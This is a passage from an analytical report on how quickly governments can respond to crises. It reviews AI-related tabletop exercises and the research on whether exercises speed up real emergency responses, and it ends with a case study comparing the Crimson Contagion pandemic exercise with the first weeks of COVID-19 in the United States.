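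A group can therefore lose time even when everyone has the same intelligence report, because its members disagree about what the event means. If officials had agreed beforehand which test results would count as AGI for policy purposes, they could start by discussing what to do. They would still disagree about whether AGI confers a lasting lead, since a definition wouldn't settle that question.

Bypassing normal process would make it faster to obtain authority, but the benefit depends on the measure. Players often proposed capital investment, looser energy rules and access for AI companies to sensitive or even classified government data, all of which would speed up American AI development. If the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, these measures might shorten the warning window as well as the response time. Normal process also gives other departments and government lawyers a chance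 to object. Similarly, teams in Intelligence Rising acted fastest when they wanted to hold back a rival.

Girven lists the ability to act quickly among the common themes of the six runs, along with technical verification and better arrangements for dealing with AI developers. The players' disagreements suggest that verification should come first, because a government that can act within days on a false claim of AGI may be worse off than one that takes a month.

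### Deciding whether it is a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, using the Day After method with two turns.

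The scenario concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a developer that the players' government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are exploiting it on a large scale for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same capabilities and few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

These players knew from the start what kind of attacker they faced, but they had no agreed point at which a stream of cyberattacks stops being a routine problem for the responsible agencies and becomes a national crisis. As a result, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They asked for such thresholds, or triggers, to be agreed in advance.

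The condition in a trigger has to be something the government can observe. If the trigger for a national crisis were cyberattacks closing hospitals in three regions (an invented example), officials could check with the hospitals. A condition such as "the model can now break into well-defended networks unaided" might give earlier warning, but somebody has to test the model. The officials in the exercise had no trustworthy way to do this and relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the risks, so they could have ended up debating whether such a condition had been met.

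They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attack, so they could not work out what to protect first. The Robot Insurgency players had turned to a list of infrastructure sectors for much the same reason. Such an assessment is slow, but an agency can finish it in an ordinary year, and it would also be useful against attackers who don't use AI.

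Even with better information, the government would have had reason to hesitate, because it had promoted the developer as a national champion. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments can also use their support for developers, through public funding and procurement, as leverage to obtain more information. A government would have to make disclosure a condition of the contract long before it needs the information.

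In the second turn, the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT. A company can restrict access to a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so the warning window for restricting access closes when the weights become public. After that, a government has to rely mainly on protecting the targets and pursuing the attackers. Much of any plan the officials had made in the first turn to put pressure on one developer would no longer have applied.

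The officials also found international negotiation too slow for the crisis and wanted multilateral arrangements that could activate quickly. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. All the players in a session belonged to the same cabinet, so their view of negotiation probably came more from experience of real diplomacy than from the exercise. That view still has some value, because serving policymakers know how long governments take to agree on a text even if they aren't AI experts.

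### Acting before the crisis

Some exercises put more emphasis on what should happen before senior officials meet. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, people misuse AI models to create new biological threats. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

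Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, even though they learned of the crisis from a briefing, which gave them little reason to think about detection. Such surveillance is also a relatively safe investment, even for a government that doubts the scenario, because spotting an unfamiliar virus early is useful whether the virus came from an AI model, a laboratory accident or an animal.

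Participants agreed less about what to do about AI itself. They disagreed about whether it makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular dangerous groups. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and consider when a biological threat should lead to deterrence or escalation. Early warning would give officials more time to debate these questions, but they would still have to resolve them.

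Canada's main exercise of this kind did not simulate a crisis meeting. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, among them security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, set out the five possible worlds of 2030 that they discussed:

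- AI progress has stalled near its present level.
- AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and its users can mostly control it, although society has become more vulnerable.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- A single actor controls one.
- At least one superintelligence is beyond anyone's control.

For the last of these worlds, the workshop's summary proposes international cooperation to prevent anyone from developing such a system, but offers no plan for responding if someone does. Other recommendations also need to be in force early. Scientists from many countries would help define capability thresholds above which a developer needs permission to build a system. Governments would also prepare for cooperation they might need later. If the leading AI powers were unwilling, other countries would draft agreements for them to join.

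Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that AGI or superintelligence could be as little as one to two years away, so they want governments to raise awareness, improve understanding and develop policy in parallel. But the workshop offers little direct evidence about delay, because it was not timed and participants did not have to make any decisions. Its key messages also combine the discussion with background literature, and participants had received a paper on the scenarios in advance, so it is hard to tell which ideas the officials arrived at themselves.

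Companies can also prepare without waiting for a new law. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises to identify what business and civil society could do under existing conditions. They suggest that the largest developers and cloud providers keep formal routes for escalating a problem. Smaller companies that use AI could name an executive responsible for it, keep an inventory of where they use it and have procedures for a human to override it in important applications. The Robot Insurgency players did not know what was running and lacked a way to stop it, and such inventories and overrides would help with both. Purchasers, investors and insurers could reward companies that take these steps. The proposals are sensible, but they also draw on the research and interviews, so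 they cannot be credited to the exercises alone.

### Where the delays fall

The table sorts the main delays and missing capabilities by the five parts of response time. Some could go in more than one row. For instance, a channel to China helps with both reaching an agreement and carrying it out.

| Part of the response | What players lacked or could not agree on | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Biological surveillance and early warning; monitoring of who is obtaining new weapons | Viral Uplift |
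| | Knowledge of the most advanced AI work at home and abroad | Two Moonshots |
| Diagnosing | Who launched the attack, and whether it was deliberate | Robot Insurgency |
| | A check on claims to have reached AGI | Two Moonshots |
| | Independent testing of AI models | Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
| | An assessment of which systems are most exposed | Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
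| Deciding | A threshold for declaring a crisis | European exercises |
| | A shared view of how much time remains | Two Moonshots |
| | The side effects of emergency measures; rules for engaging an autonomous AI | Robot Insurgency |
| Obtaining authority and money | A faster route than normal government process | Two Moonshots |
| | International agreements that can activate quickly | European exercises |
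| Carrying out | Targeted shutdown with companies' help; backup systems; trusted communications | Robot Insurgency |
| | A back channel to China | Robot Insurgency |
| | Prepared messages for the public or for the most exposed organisations | Robot Insurgency, European exercises |

Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises all lost time working out what was happening, although the three crises had little else in common. In each, the government depended on private companies for facts or expertise it could not easily supply itself. A permanent team with the ability to test AI models and a right to the developers' information would have helped in all three. International coordination was also a recurring difficulty. China was the hardest partner in the American games, while in the European ones it was hard to coordinate with allies as well as adversaries.

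This agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of runs. RAND designed or helped to design all the simulated cabinet meetings, and the same few researchers wrote many of the reports. The Day After AGI series is also meant to collect missing capabilities and playbooks, so it will produce a list of gaps whoever plays. The European sessions add the most support, because serving officials in three other countries, given a different scenario with a known type of attacker, also found that they depended on developers.

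The lists also rarely rank their items by importance. Players could ask for shutdown switches, backup systems and a secure telephone network in the same two hours without having to pay for any of them. Viral Uplift is an exception because it names a top priority. RAND intends to give players some of the missing capabilities and playbooks in later runs of Robot Insurgency to find out which ones help. Under FEMA's standard, the items on these lists count as findings rather than corrective actions.

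Money hardly appears in the table, and legal authority appears mainly as normal process that some players wanted to bypass. The format makes this likely, because the meeting ends once players recommend a course of action to the president. Nobody has to find the statute that permits a shutdown, defend the shutdown in court or pay the companies that lose business. Yet resources were the most common obstacle to response in the real outbreaks that Bochner and colleagues studied. In the invented 82-day example, a government that took the players' most frequent advice and made diagnosis instantaneous would still respond 15 days too late.

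## What an exercise can and cannot measure about speed

The published accounts of the AI exercises contain many remarks about slow governments but no measured response times. Timing the players would not have provided them, because the designers had fixed most of the durations in advance. What we can learn about speed from a game depends on how game time compares with real time and on which parts of a response the players actually carry out.

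### Game time and real time

A turn of Intelligence Rising represents about two years. If the players finish it in an hour, each minute at the table covers 12 days, and a government team that argues for five minutes uses up two months, though nobody plays as if that were so. The AI Futures Project's clock runs more slowly, at about three days a minute. In either exercise, we can't infer how long a cabinet would argue from how long the players do.

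In RAND's Day After exercises, game time moves at two speeds. It passes roughly as it would in a real meeting while the players talk, then skips ahead a week in the Robot Insurgency story before the second briefing. The players sit through about two of that week's 168 hours. A real government would do most of its work in the remaining hours. Investigators would examine infected machines, lawyers would check what the president may order, and staff would argue over the options paper for the next meeting. In the exercise, Smith and colleagues gave the players courses of action that their imaginary staffs had already prepared. The players also read these options without the fatigue that a week of late nights and poor sleep would cause.

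Exercise Socrates, the simulated attack on Manchester's airport, ran in real time, so delays in passing messages were real and an observer could have timed them. But a day of real-time play covers only a day of crisis, so nobody could play out an eight-year AI race this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that the largest wargames, which can last more than a week, take anywhere from months to over a year to plan.

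| Part of the response | Intelligence Rising | Day After exercises | Exercise Socrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Facilitator announces events | A briefing reports the crisis | The scenario announces the attack |
| Diagnosing | Mostly left out | Players discuss it, then the script gives the answer | Staff assess simulated casualties in real time |
| Deciding | Real choices, at most two policies a turn | Real discussion of ready-made options in a fixed slot | Real decisions, using a draft plan |
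| Obtaining authority and money | Facilitator's ruling, sometimes with dice | Left out | Hospital capacities set beforehand |
| Carrying out | Usually complete when the turn ends | Left out | Real messages and procedures, simulated patients |

In all three, someone tells the players that something has happened, so none of them tests detection. In the invented 82-day response, a Day After exercise would cover the 10 days of deciding and some of the 7 days of diagnosing. The other 65 days go to steps before or after the meeting. The exercise doesn't measure how long deciding takes either, because the session lasts two hours however hard the players find the problem.

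Leaving out a slow layer of government has produced a false finding about speed before. From 1979 to 2001, the US Naval War College ran an annual Global War Game. In the 2000 edition, the players were on the brink of war and had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts stood in for the entire national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the group made quick and aggressive decisions, and the players struck first and won a crushing victory. The verdict afterwards was that computer networks had given commanders a valuable "speed of command". Rubel, who chaired the College's wargaming department, rejects that verdict in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) because the simulated national leadership was too unrealistic to support it. The Day After exercises have a similar gap one level down, because they leave out the departments and their lawyers.

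### Why a game's delays can mislead

Two conditions make responses faster in an exercise than in a real crisis. First, players know they have been invited to an AI crisis exercise, so those at a Day After AGI session will almost certainly suspect AI, whereas health workers in the outbreaks Bochner and colleagues studied often did not suspect the disease. Second, RAND scheduled its sessions for dates when it was confident of getting at least ten people, so nobody had to find officials who were away.

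It is harder to tell whether the choice of players makes responses faster or slower than they would be in reality. Most of RAND's players were analysts, and in 25 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. They may recognise a dangerous system sooner than a finance minister would, or they may lose time debating distinctions the minister would ignore. Some roles are also hard to play. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

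In Rubel's experience, players also take more risks than real commanders because no lives are at stake and nothing comes after the last move. He quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under". Strain might make leaders hesitate or rush, and a game does little to show which.

Facilitators can also determine how long a response takes. In games without strict rules, Rubel explains, umpires sometimes start from the situation that the sponsors need and work backwards to what must have happened. Tecott (2022) similarly complains in *Article Review 157* that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, with teaching or research aims of their own, and may push the game where they want it to go without admitting it. Any delay set this way is an umpire's decision rather than a measurement, and such decisions partly account for the slow governments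 in Intelligence Rising.

Chance can also distort the result of an exercise. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small fleet destroyed a larger one after five lucky dice rolls in a row, at odds of about three in ten thousand. A thousand repeats would have shown how unlikely this result was, but most wargames are run only once. RAND did better, running each scenario in its after-action reports between four and ten times.

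However, repeating an exercise does not remove a bias that every run shares. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to findings that came up in more games. The same senior people kept attending and making the same comments, so a finding's frequency depended partly on who was there. RAND plans to look for trends across its scenarios and will need to watch for this problem. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators also exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

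The AI exercises lack a proper comparison group, so if a group with a playbook decided quickly, we would not know how fast it would have decided without one. The AI Futures Project came closest with two pause games that differed in which government wanted a pause, but each was a single session. RAND made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, but these did not isolate the effect of any one factor.

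Several of these faults make decisions faster in a game than in real life. The officials in RAND Europe's sessions had a prepared scenario, no lawyers to consult and no other work that afternoon, yet they still spent time debating whether they faced a crisis at all. A real cabinet would probably take longer. That inference doesn't work for a game whose designers slowed government down on purpose. Quick agreement in a two-hour game also shows very little about how long a government would need.

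### What wargamers claim for their games

Wargamers mostly concede that games can't predict what will happen. Rubel calls the knowledge they produce "indicative", meaning that at best it shows what could happen and what might cause it.

The reasoning rests on work by John Hanley, who sorts problems by how much about them is unknown. In the simplest, an engineer can calculate the answer. The next kind is governed by chance, and the kind after that depends on an opponent's choices. In the last kind, people do not understand the structure of the problem itself. Hanley thinks wargames suit these problems because games are loosely structured too. The available response time is one of his examples of what may be unknown in such a problem. But a designer has to assume a response time to make the game run, so that figure can't be treated as a finding.

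The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make a more ambitious case in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, which recommends games for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. They argue that games come closer to real decisions than surveys do because players become absorbed, senior players resemble actual decision-makers, people interact, and everyone faces the consequences of their own choices. They still think games are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen.

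Tecott finds this too modest in one respect, because if repeated, well-designed games can identify what causes a behaviour, they should also improve estimates of how likely it is. But Tecott also doubts that people facing imaginary deaths think as leaders facing real ones would, and advises researchers not to use a game where real data are readily available. Such data are available for some parts of response time. Governments have dated records of how long emergency laws, court challenges and urgent purchases took, and these are better evidence on the authority and money step than simulated meetings.

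Games are useful because they reveal things nobody had thought to check. In one homeland security game, a US state's emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. That is true however artificial the scenario was, and knowing it could save a state days. In RAND's games about an invasion of the Baltic states, players repeatedly realised that the Russian border was so close to the capitals that defending forces would have to be in place already. The evidence for this finding about response time comes from the map rather than from how the game played out.

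Bartels (2017) argues in *Adding Shots on Target* that a game's results should serve as hypotheses, because the players are often not the people who would decide and several layers of bureaucracy are missing. Researchers then test these hypotheses with models, historical studies or exercises using real forces. In one example, from a RAND project on conflict in space, the team ran a short game to see whether people behaved as its mathematical model of escalation predicted. The players escalated to look strong, as expected, but they also took actions purely to signal their intentions. The model had left out such actions, and the team decided to add them.

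The AI exercises could contribute to a cycle like this. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a detailed list of infrastructure to unplug. A government could ask the relevant departments to produce that list, which the exercise had only shown to be missing, and measure how many days they took.

Rubel gives less credit to sessions whose only data are what people said, and he would not count them as real games. Wargamers disparagingly call such a session a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". The Day After exercises belong in this group because no opponent responds to the players. This hardly matters for RAND's stated purpose, since a discussion is a good way to record which questions officials ask and which options they find they lack, although it can't show how often or how fast anything would happen.

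### Do exercised organisations respond faster?

Hospitals and rescue services can check their exercises against real emergencies, which isn't possible for the AI games. Researchers who study training often use the Kirkpatrick scale, which has four levels: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Response time belongs to the fourth level, but nearly all the research on exercises measures only the first two.

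In 2017, Skryabina led a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject, covering 86 studies of health emergency exercises, 65 of them American. Participants learned more about plans and procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations mainly found gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at effects on everyday work or on a real emergency, and the review could not establish whether the gains lasted or improved a response. It does not list faster response among the benefits. In another review, Carlström cites work from 2004 in which Perry found that exercises had rather limited effects, contrary to what Carlström describes as a widespread assumption that they make people better at handling emergencies.

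Later reviews have not filled the gap. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* includes 20 studies published between 2001 and 2021, but it judges effectiveness by what happened in the exercises, so a good result means that people did well in a simulation. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies with lessons on exercise design, ten of which each describe a single exercise. The evidence is mostly surveys, debriefs and the organisers' own reflections, and none of the 15 reports using recorded response times as data. Only six gave enough detail to satisfy more than half of the quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues were not specifically looking for studies of effectiveness, but they too call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped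 area of research.

Evaluators still rely on participants' confidence. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* (2026) reports that 17 participants rated their own abilities about 35 percentage points higher on average after a field exercise on infectious disease in a port, and calls the improvement robust. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared after a tabletop. Confidence may well be useful, since people who trust a plan are more likely to use it, but a confident team can still be slow. Participants who have just spent a day on an exercise may also be inclined to think it was useful.

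Skryabina and colleagues' study of the Manchester Arena bombing remains the best of this research because it compares people who responded to real attacks. It made 18 comparisons between 36 respondents who had been in a recent exercise and 50 who had not, and found one significant difference, in how people rated their own training. That difference is probably genuine even with so many comparisons, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand.

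The contrast between the two Manchester exercises is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Five of 13 respondents (38 per cent) said the Elsa tabletop had helped, and three of those five had also been at Socrates. For Socrates, 24 of 28 said it had helped. Respondents filled in the survey roughly three to seven months after the bombing, and the study has no timings to check their memories against.

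No study covered here times a real response and compares organisations that had exercised with ones that had not. This doesn't show that exercises fail to save time. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are so rare that researchers can make little use of statistics to find out what predicts a good response. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) mapped published evidence on European preparedness. Of its 21 observations on exercises and learning, seven included evidence from a completed exercise and one included evidence from a real event.

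### Designs that would measure speed

An exercise can produce real timings if people in it do a real task. Rubel points out that the staff in a command post really do pass messages and make decisions, even though the war is imaginary. Researchers can therefore treat records of that work as experimental data if they repeat the game often enough, and some have done so with simple games.

The equipment can be simple. Evaluators would write down when each piece of news arrived, when it reached someone able to act on it, when that person decided, and when the order reached whoever had to carry it out. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that video has worked well for evaluation, and a recording also shows when each event happened. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a relatively cheap way to simulate a mass-casualty response.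 *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that it creates time pressure similar to that of a live drill.

Standard scoring makes exercises comparable. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* studied two full-scale aircraft accident exercises, held in 2008 and 2010 with the same set-up. Evaluators with the same training stood at fixed places and scored both the staff's performance and the likely harm to patients. Command at the scene scored higher the second time. Two exercises are too few to show why, but they show that such a comparison is possible. Scoring harm alongside speed is also wise, because a team can save time by making worse decisions.

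Unannounced drills would put detection back into the exercise. The English health service already requires hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months. In an AI version, organisers might call a developer's emergency contact at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, report a simulated theft of model weights, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can restrict access, and then someone in government who can act. The drill would at least show whether the phone number works, but it would not test whether anyone believes the warning, because callers would have to say immediately that it was a drill to avoid setting off a real alarm.

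The natural way to test whether a playbook saves time is to use the design Tecott describes, in which "treatment" games include the playbook and "control" games do not. An article in Lawfare also recommends controlled experiments, as a remedy for designers judging the outcomes of their own games. RAND's planned reruns of Robot Insurgency are a partial step toward such a test. As Smith and colleagues describe them, players would critique prewritten playbooks so that RAND could improve them. This is a sensible way to write a better playbook, but it does not show whether the playbook saves time.

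To measure that, RAND would have to assign groups to the two versions by lot, change nothing else between them, as Bartels advises, and let the meeting run until the players agree. Outside experts who did not know which groups had the playbook could then judge the decisions. The number of runs needed depends on how much groups vary. A standard approximation for the number in each arm is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

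where σ is the standard deviation of decision times and δ is the saving to be detected. The two constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that σ is 15 minutes and the playbook saves 15 minutes. RAND would need about 16 runs with it and 16 without, which is feasible for an organisation that managed 52 runs in about a year. If the playbook saved half as much, the number would rise to about 63 of each.

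Even a clear result would only be about minutes in a meeting, while the longest step in the invented response was the 30 days it took to find authority and money. That step needs a different test. A government could give its lawyers a detailed fictional case, ask for a signed draft of an order to pause work at a named data centre, and record how long the draft took and which office delayed it. Procurement staff could do the same with a contract for inspectors. Neither test needs a cabinet or a dramatic scenario.

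Small real emergencies could supply the missing comparison group. The study by Watakulsin and colleagues includes 1,435 outbreak events with dated stages from Thailand alone. If health authorities also recorded which districts had held an exercise in the previous year, researchers could check whether those districts responded sooner. More motivated districts probably hold more exercises and respond faster anyway, so a fair test would randomly choose which districts exercise first. This would measure how exercises affect response time, though for outbreaks rather than AI.

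## Crimson Contagion and the first weeks of COVID-19

On 16 August 2019, American officials finished a four-day exercise about a new respiratory virus spreading from China. On 21 January 2020, 158 days later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed the country's first case of COVID-19. The organisers of the exercise left a detailed list of gaps, and the main federal decisions of early 2020 have public dates, so we can check what became of each gap in a real emergency. However, nobody planned this as a test of whether exercises speed up responses, and it has no proper comparison group.

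### A pandemic joined on day 47

The preparedness office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), headed by Robert Kadlec, ran Crimson Contagion. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes four events. HHS staff held an internal tabletop on 23 and 24 January 2019, and officials from the city of Chicago, the state of Illinois and the federal government held another on 10 April. A seminar on 14 and 15 May covered how the federal government would organise its response. The series ended with a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August, in which more than 35 real operations centres took part.

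Crimson Contagion was far larger than any of the AI exercises. Twelve states took part, along with the White House National Security Council and 19 other federal bodies. They were joined by 87 hospitals, over 100 private organisations working in health, 74 health departments or coalitions at local or regional level, and 15 Native American tribes and pueblos.

In the scenario, tourists fall ill in China and fly home carrying a new strain of H7N9 bird flu. It passes easily from person to person and first appears in the United States in Chicago. Play began 47 days after the first American case. By then, the health secretary had declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccines did not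 match the new strain but could serve as a first, priming dose, and one common class of antiviral drugs worked against it.

Because the exercise started late, participants did not have to notice the virus, develop a test for it or decide how seriously to take the first few cases. In the real pandemic, day 47 fell on 8 March 2020. The exercise therefore skipped almost exactly the weeks in which the United States lost the most time, much as the AI Futures Project's exercise skips the years before a superhuman coder exists.

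### What the players ran into

HHS lists four strategic gaps, although it counts three in its summary. The first concerned authority. Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response to an influenza pandemic, but HHS had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. FEMA can assign and fund such tasks after a hurricane. A 2016 presidential directive let another department take the lead without giving it these powers, while a 2003 directive still named the homeland security secretary as the lead. Some participants thought HHS led the whole response. Others thought it led the medical side and FEMA led the rest. Participants followed the second arrangement in the exercise, and many still did not know whom to report to.

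The second gap was money. FEMA's disaster fund depends on the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, whose definition of a "major disaster" does not mention pandemics. The president could declare an "emergency", which the law defines more broadly, but HHS considered a nationwide declaration unlikely and doubted that the fund could be used to buy vaccines. HHS would have to ask Congress for money instead, and it said the money often isn't usable until more than two months after the request.

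The third gap followed from the second. HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified the new strain, and participants put the cost of vaccine manufacturing alone at $6.2 billion. While HHS waited, other countries would buy up the masks and drugs.

The fourth gap was manufacturing. The United States lacked the factories or raw materials for almost everything it would need, including vaccines, masks, needles and syringes, and other countries would probably keep their own supplies. Participants could not work out how much it would help to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

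Many smaller problems cost time directly:

- **Data systems.** HHS and FEMA used different software. Staff had to retype a request from one system into the other, wait for an answer and then retype that.
- **Requests for supplies.** There was no standard form, so states wrote essay-style requests. Federal offices often failed to acknowledge them, and states sent them again, which added to the backlog.
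- **Allocations.** One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and HHS refused, having made its own assessment of the state's needs. The state had thought the ventilators were already set aside for it.
- **Grants.** Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect federal grants to the response. Officials agreed verbally but never in writing, so local governments could not have spent the money.
- **Remote work.** Agencies told staff to work from home and found that they had too few laptops and too little network capacity.

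The functional exercise used real staff and communication channels, so some of these delays are closer to measurements than anything in the AI games. On the first day, federal staff in New England asked for help with crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment when hospitals are overwhelmed. Nobody had answered by the end of the fourth day. HHS admits that the exercise itself caused some of the confusion. Officials would probably have settled the conference call schedule by day 47 of a real response, and the CDC did not use all its usual systems for sharing information.

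Some things worked. The National Security Council called a virtual meeting at short notice, and 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined. HHS and FEMA leaders met every day and outlined how their organisations would fit together. Planners also listed the decisions that leaders would face and the information each decision would require.

One failure suggests that an agreement by itself can do little to change an agency's routine. At an earlier exercise and again at the May seminar, senior officials had agreed that HHS would write a single briefing for the White House. Three months later, on the second day of the August exercise, FEMA still sent its own briefing, with some different information, using its normal template and distribution list.

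The report has an obvious bias. Kadlec's office designed the exercise, evaluated it and wrote up the results, and the report's main recommendations would give HHS more power and money. The events of 2020 are a useful check on the report because HHS did not control them.

### Five months between the exercise and the virus

The organisers took most of the available time to produce the report. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) show that its health department presented the completed series to the city's board of health on 18 September. HHS's October draft, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, had most of the final conclusions but only a placeholder for Kadlec's covering letter. The final version has a covering message dated 9 December and a cover dated January 2020.

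| Date | Event | Days from first US case |
|---|---|---|
| 13–16 August 2019 | Functional exercise | 161 to 158 before |
| October 2019 | Draft report | about 3 months before |
| 9 December 2019 | Kadlec's covering message | 43 before |
| January 2020 | Date on the final report | same month |
| 21 January 2020 | CDC confirms the first US case | 0 |
| 23 January | HHS's disaster leadership group meets | 2 |
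| 24 February | White House asks Congress for emergency money | 34 |
| 6 March | President signs the first emergency funding law | 45 |
| 8 March | Equivalent of the day on which the exercise began | 47 |
| 10 March | First of the new money reaches HHS | 49 |
| 13 March | President declares a nationwide emergency | 52 |
| 19 March | FEMA takes over the federal response | 58 |

The months of drafting were of some use. The draft said "some states" were unclear about how federal stockpiles would reach them, and the final report changed this to a majority. Only three of the twelve states had raised the problem during play, but nearly all confirmed it at a later meeting.

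Kadlec, who directed the exercise, knew its main results in August, as did the senior FEMA and National Security Council officials who took part, so the report's late arrival is not a sufficient excuse. These officials had 158 days, which was far too short to build a mask factory but long enough to adopt a form or sign a memorandum about who would lead.

The recommendations made this less likely because they had no deadlines. Many were for an agency to "consider" or "explore" something, and others did not name a responsible body. Under FEMA's exercise doctrine, they were not yet corrective actions.

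### Waiting for the money

Much of what is known about the exercise's effect inside HHS comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2022). Kadlec's account needs to be read with some care, because he was speaking more than two years later to congressional investigators who suspected that his office had neglected medical supplies, and so had reason to stress obstacles outside his control. He also got some details wrong. He recalled 36 federal agencies in the exercise instead of 19, and dated the first warning about the virus to Monday 4 January 2020, although that date was a Saturday.

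His account of the money is clear, however, and fits the public dates. HHS had estimated that it would need $10 billion at the outset. Its emergency fund held about $60,000, and a search of its other budgets found perhaps tens of millions. US law forbids agencies to sign contracts without money to pay for them. In January, HHS could ask manufacturers what they could supply, but it could not place large orders until March.

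The exercise had identified this gap precisely, but the estimate for one part of it was too pessimistic. HHS expected to wait about two months for money after a request to Congress, and the first money in 2020 arrived after 15 days. The longer delay was the 34 days between the first case and the request. If the White House had asked on 21 January and Congress had moved at the same pace, HHS would have had money on 5 February. Congress might well have been slower when there was only one patient, but much of the delay attributed to obtaining money was a delay in deciding to ask for it.

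The exercise does not seem to have sped up that decision. Kadlec told his chief of staff in mid-January to start working out how much money HHS would need, and the estimate from August may have helped. But he could not send a request to Congress himself, and the people who could had to be convinced that the threat was serious while there were very few known American cases.

HHS's proposed remedy, a standing $10 billion fund, would have removed the need to ask for money. The recommendation came too late for the annual budget, because the president signed the spending law covering HHS on 20 December 2019, eleven days after Kadlec's covering message and before the final report came out. An earlier report might not have helped, because the shortage was already known. Kadlec had estimated in 2018 that the national medical stockpile was $3 billion to $4 billion short, and the White House budget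 office had turned down his requests for more money.

In September 2019, a month after the exercise, Kadlec's office awarded a ten-year, $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine. Kadlec told the investigators that Congress had restricted this money to biological and similar weapons threats, so he could not have spent it on masks, and that it would have made little difference anyway. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, Congress had also provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, some of which went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. In early 2020 that office used leftover Ebola money to start work on coronavirus antibodies.

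### Who was in charge

The best argument that Crimson Contagion saved time concerns relations between HHS and FEMA. Kadlec told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the exercise had shown how poorly matched the two agencies were. Each of FEMA's regions had 400 to 600 staff, while the HHS office for the same region had four to six. In November 2019 Kadlec posted one of his deputies, Edward Gabriel, to FEMA to work on the problem. The agencies met in December and planned to keep meeting about once a month.

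Gabriel fell ill and died at the beginning of January, so a corrective action that consisted largely of one person lasted less than two months. The contacts remained, though. When Kadlec asked FEMA for help later in January, weeks before FEMA took over, about eight of its staff moved into the basement of the HHS building to plan how the agencies would work together if the outbreak grew. This probably made the handover quicker, although nobody has measured by how much, and FEMA might have sent a team anyway once the virus began to spread.

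The exercise did not make the handover happen sooner. After August, officials from the two agencies discussed whether the president would have to use the Stafford Act in a pandemic. Kadlec vaguely remembered that they leaned towards yes, but he did not remember a signed agreement. The president declared a nationwide emergency under the act on 13 March, and FEMA took charge six days later. Congress had not amended the act in the meantime, so the declaration that HHS had thought unlikely was already legally possible. The gap was therefore partly due to how officials read the law.

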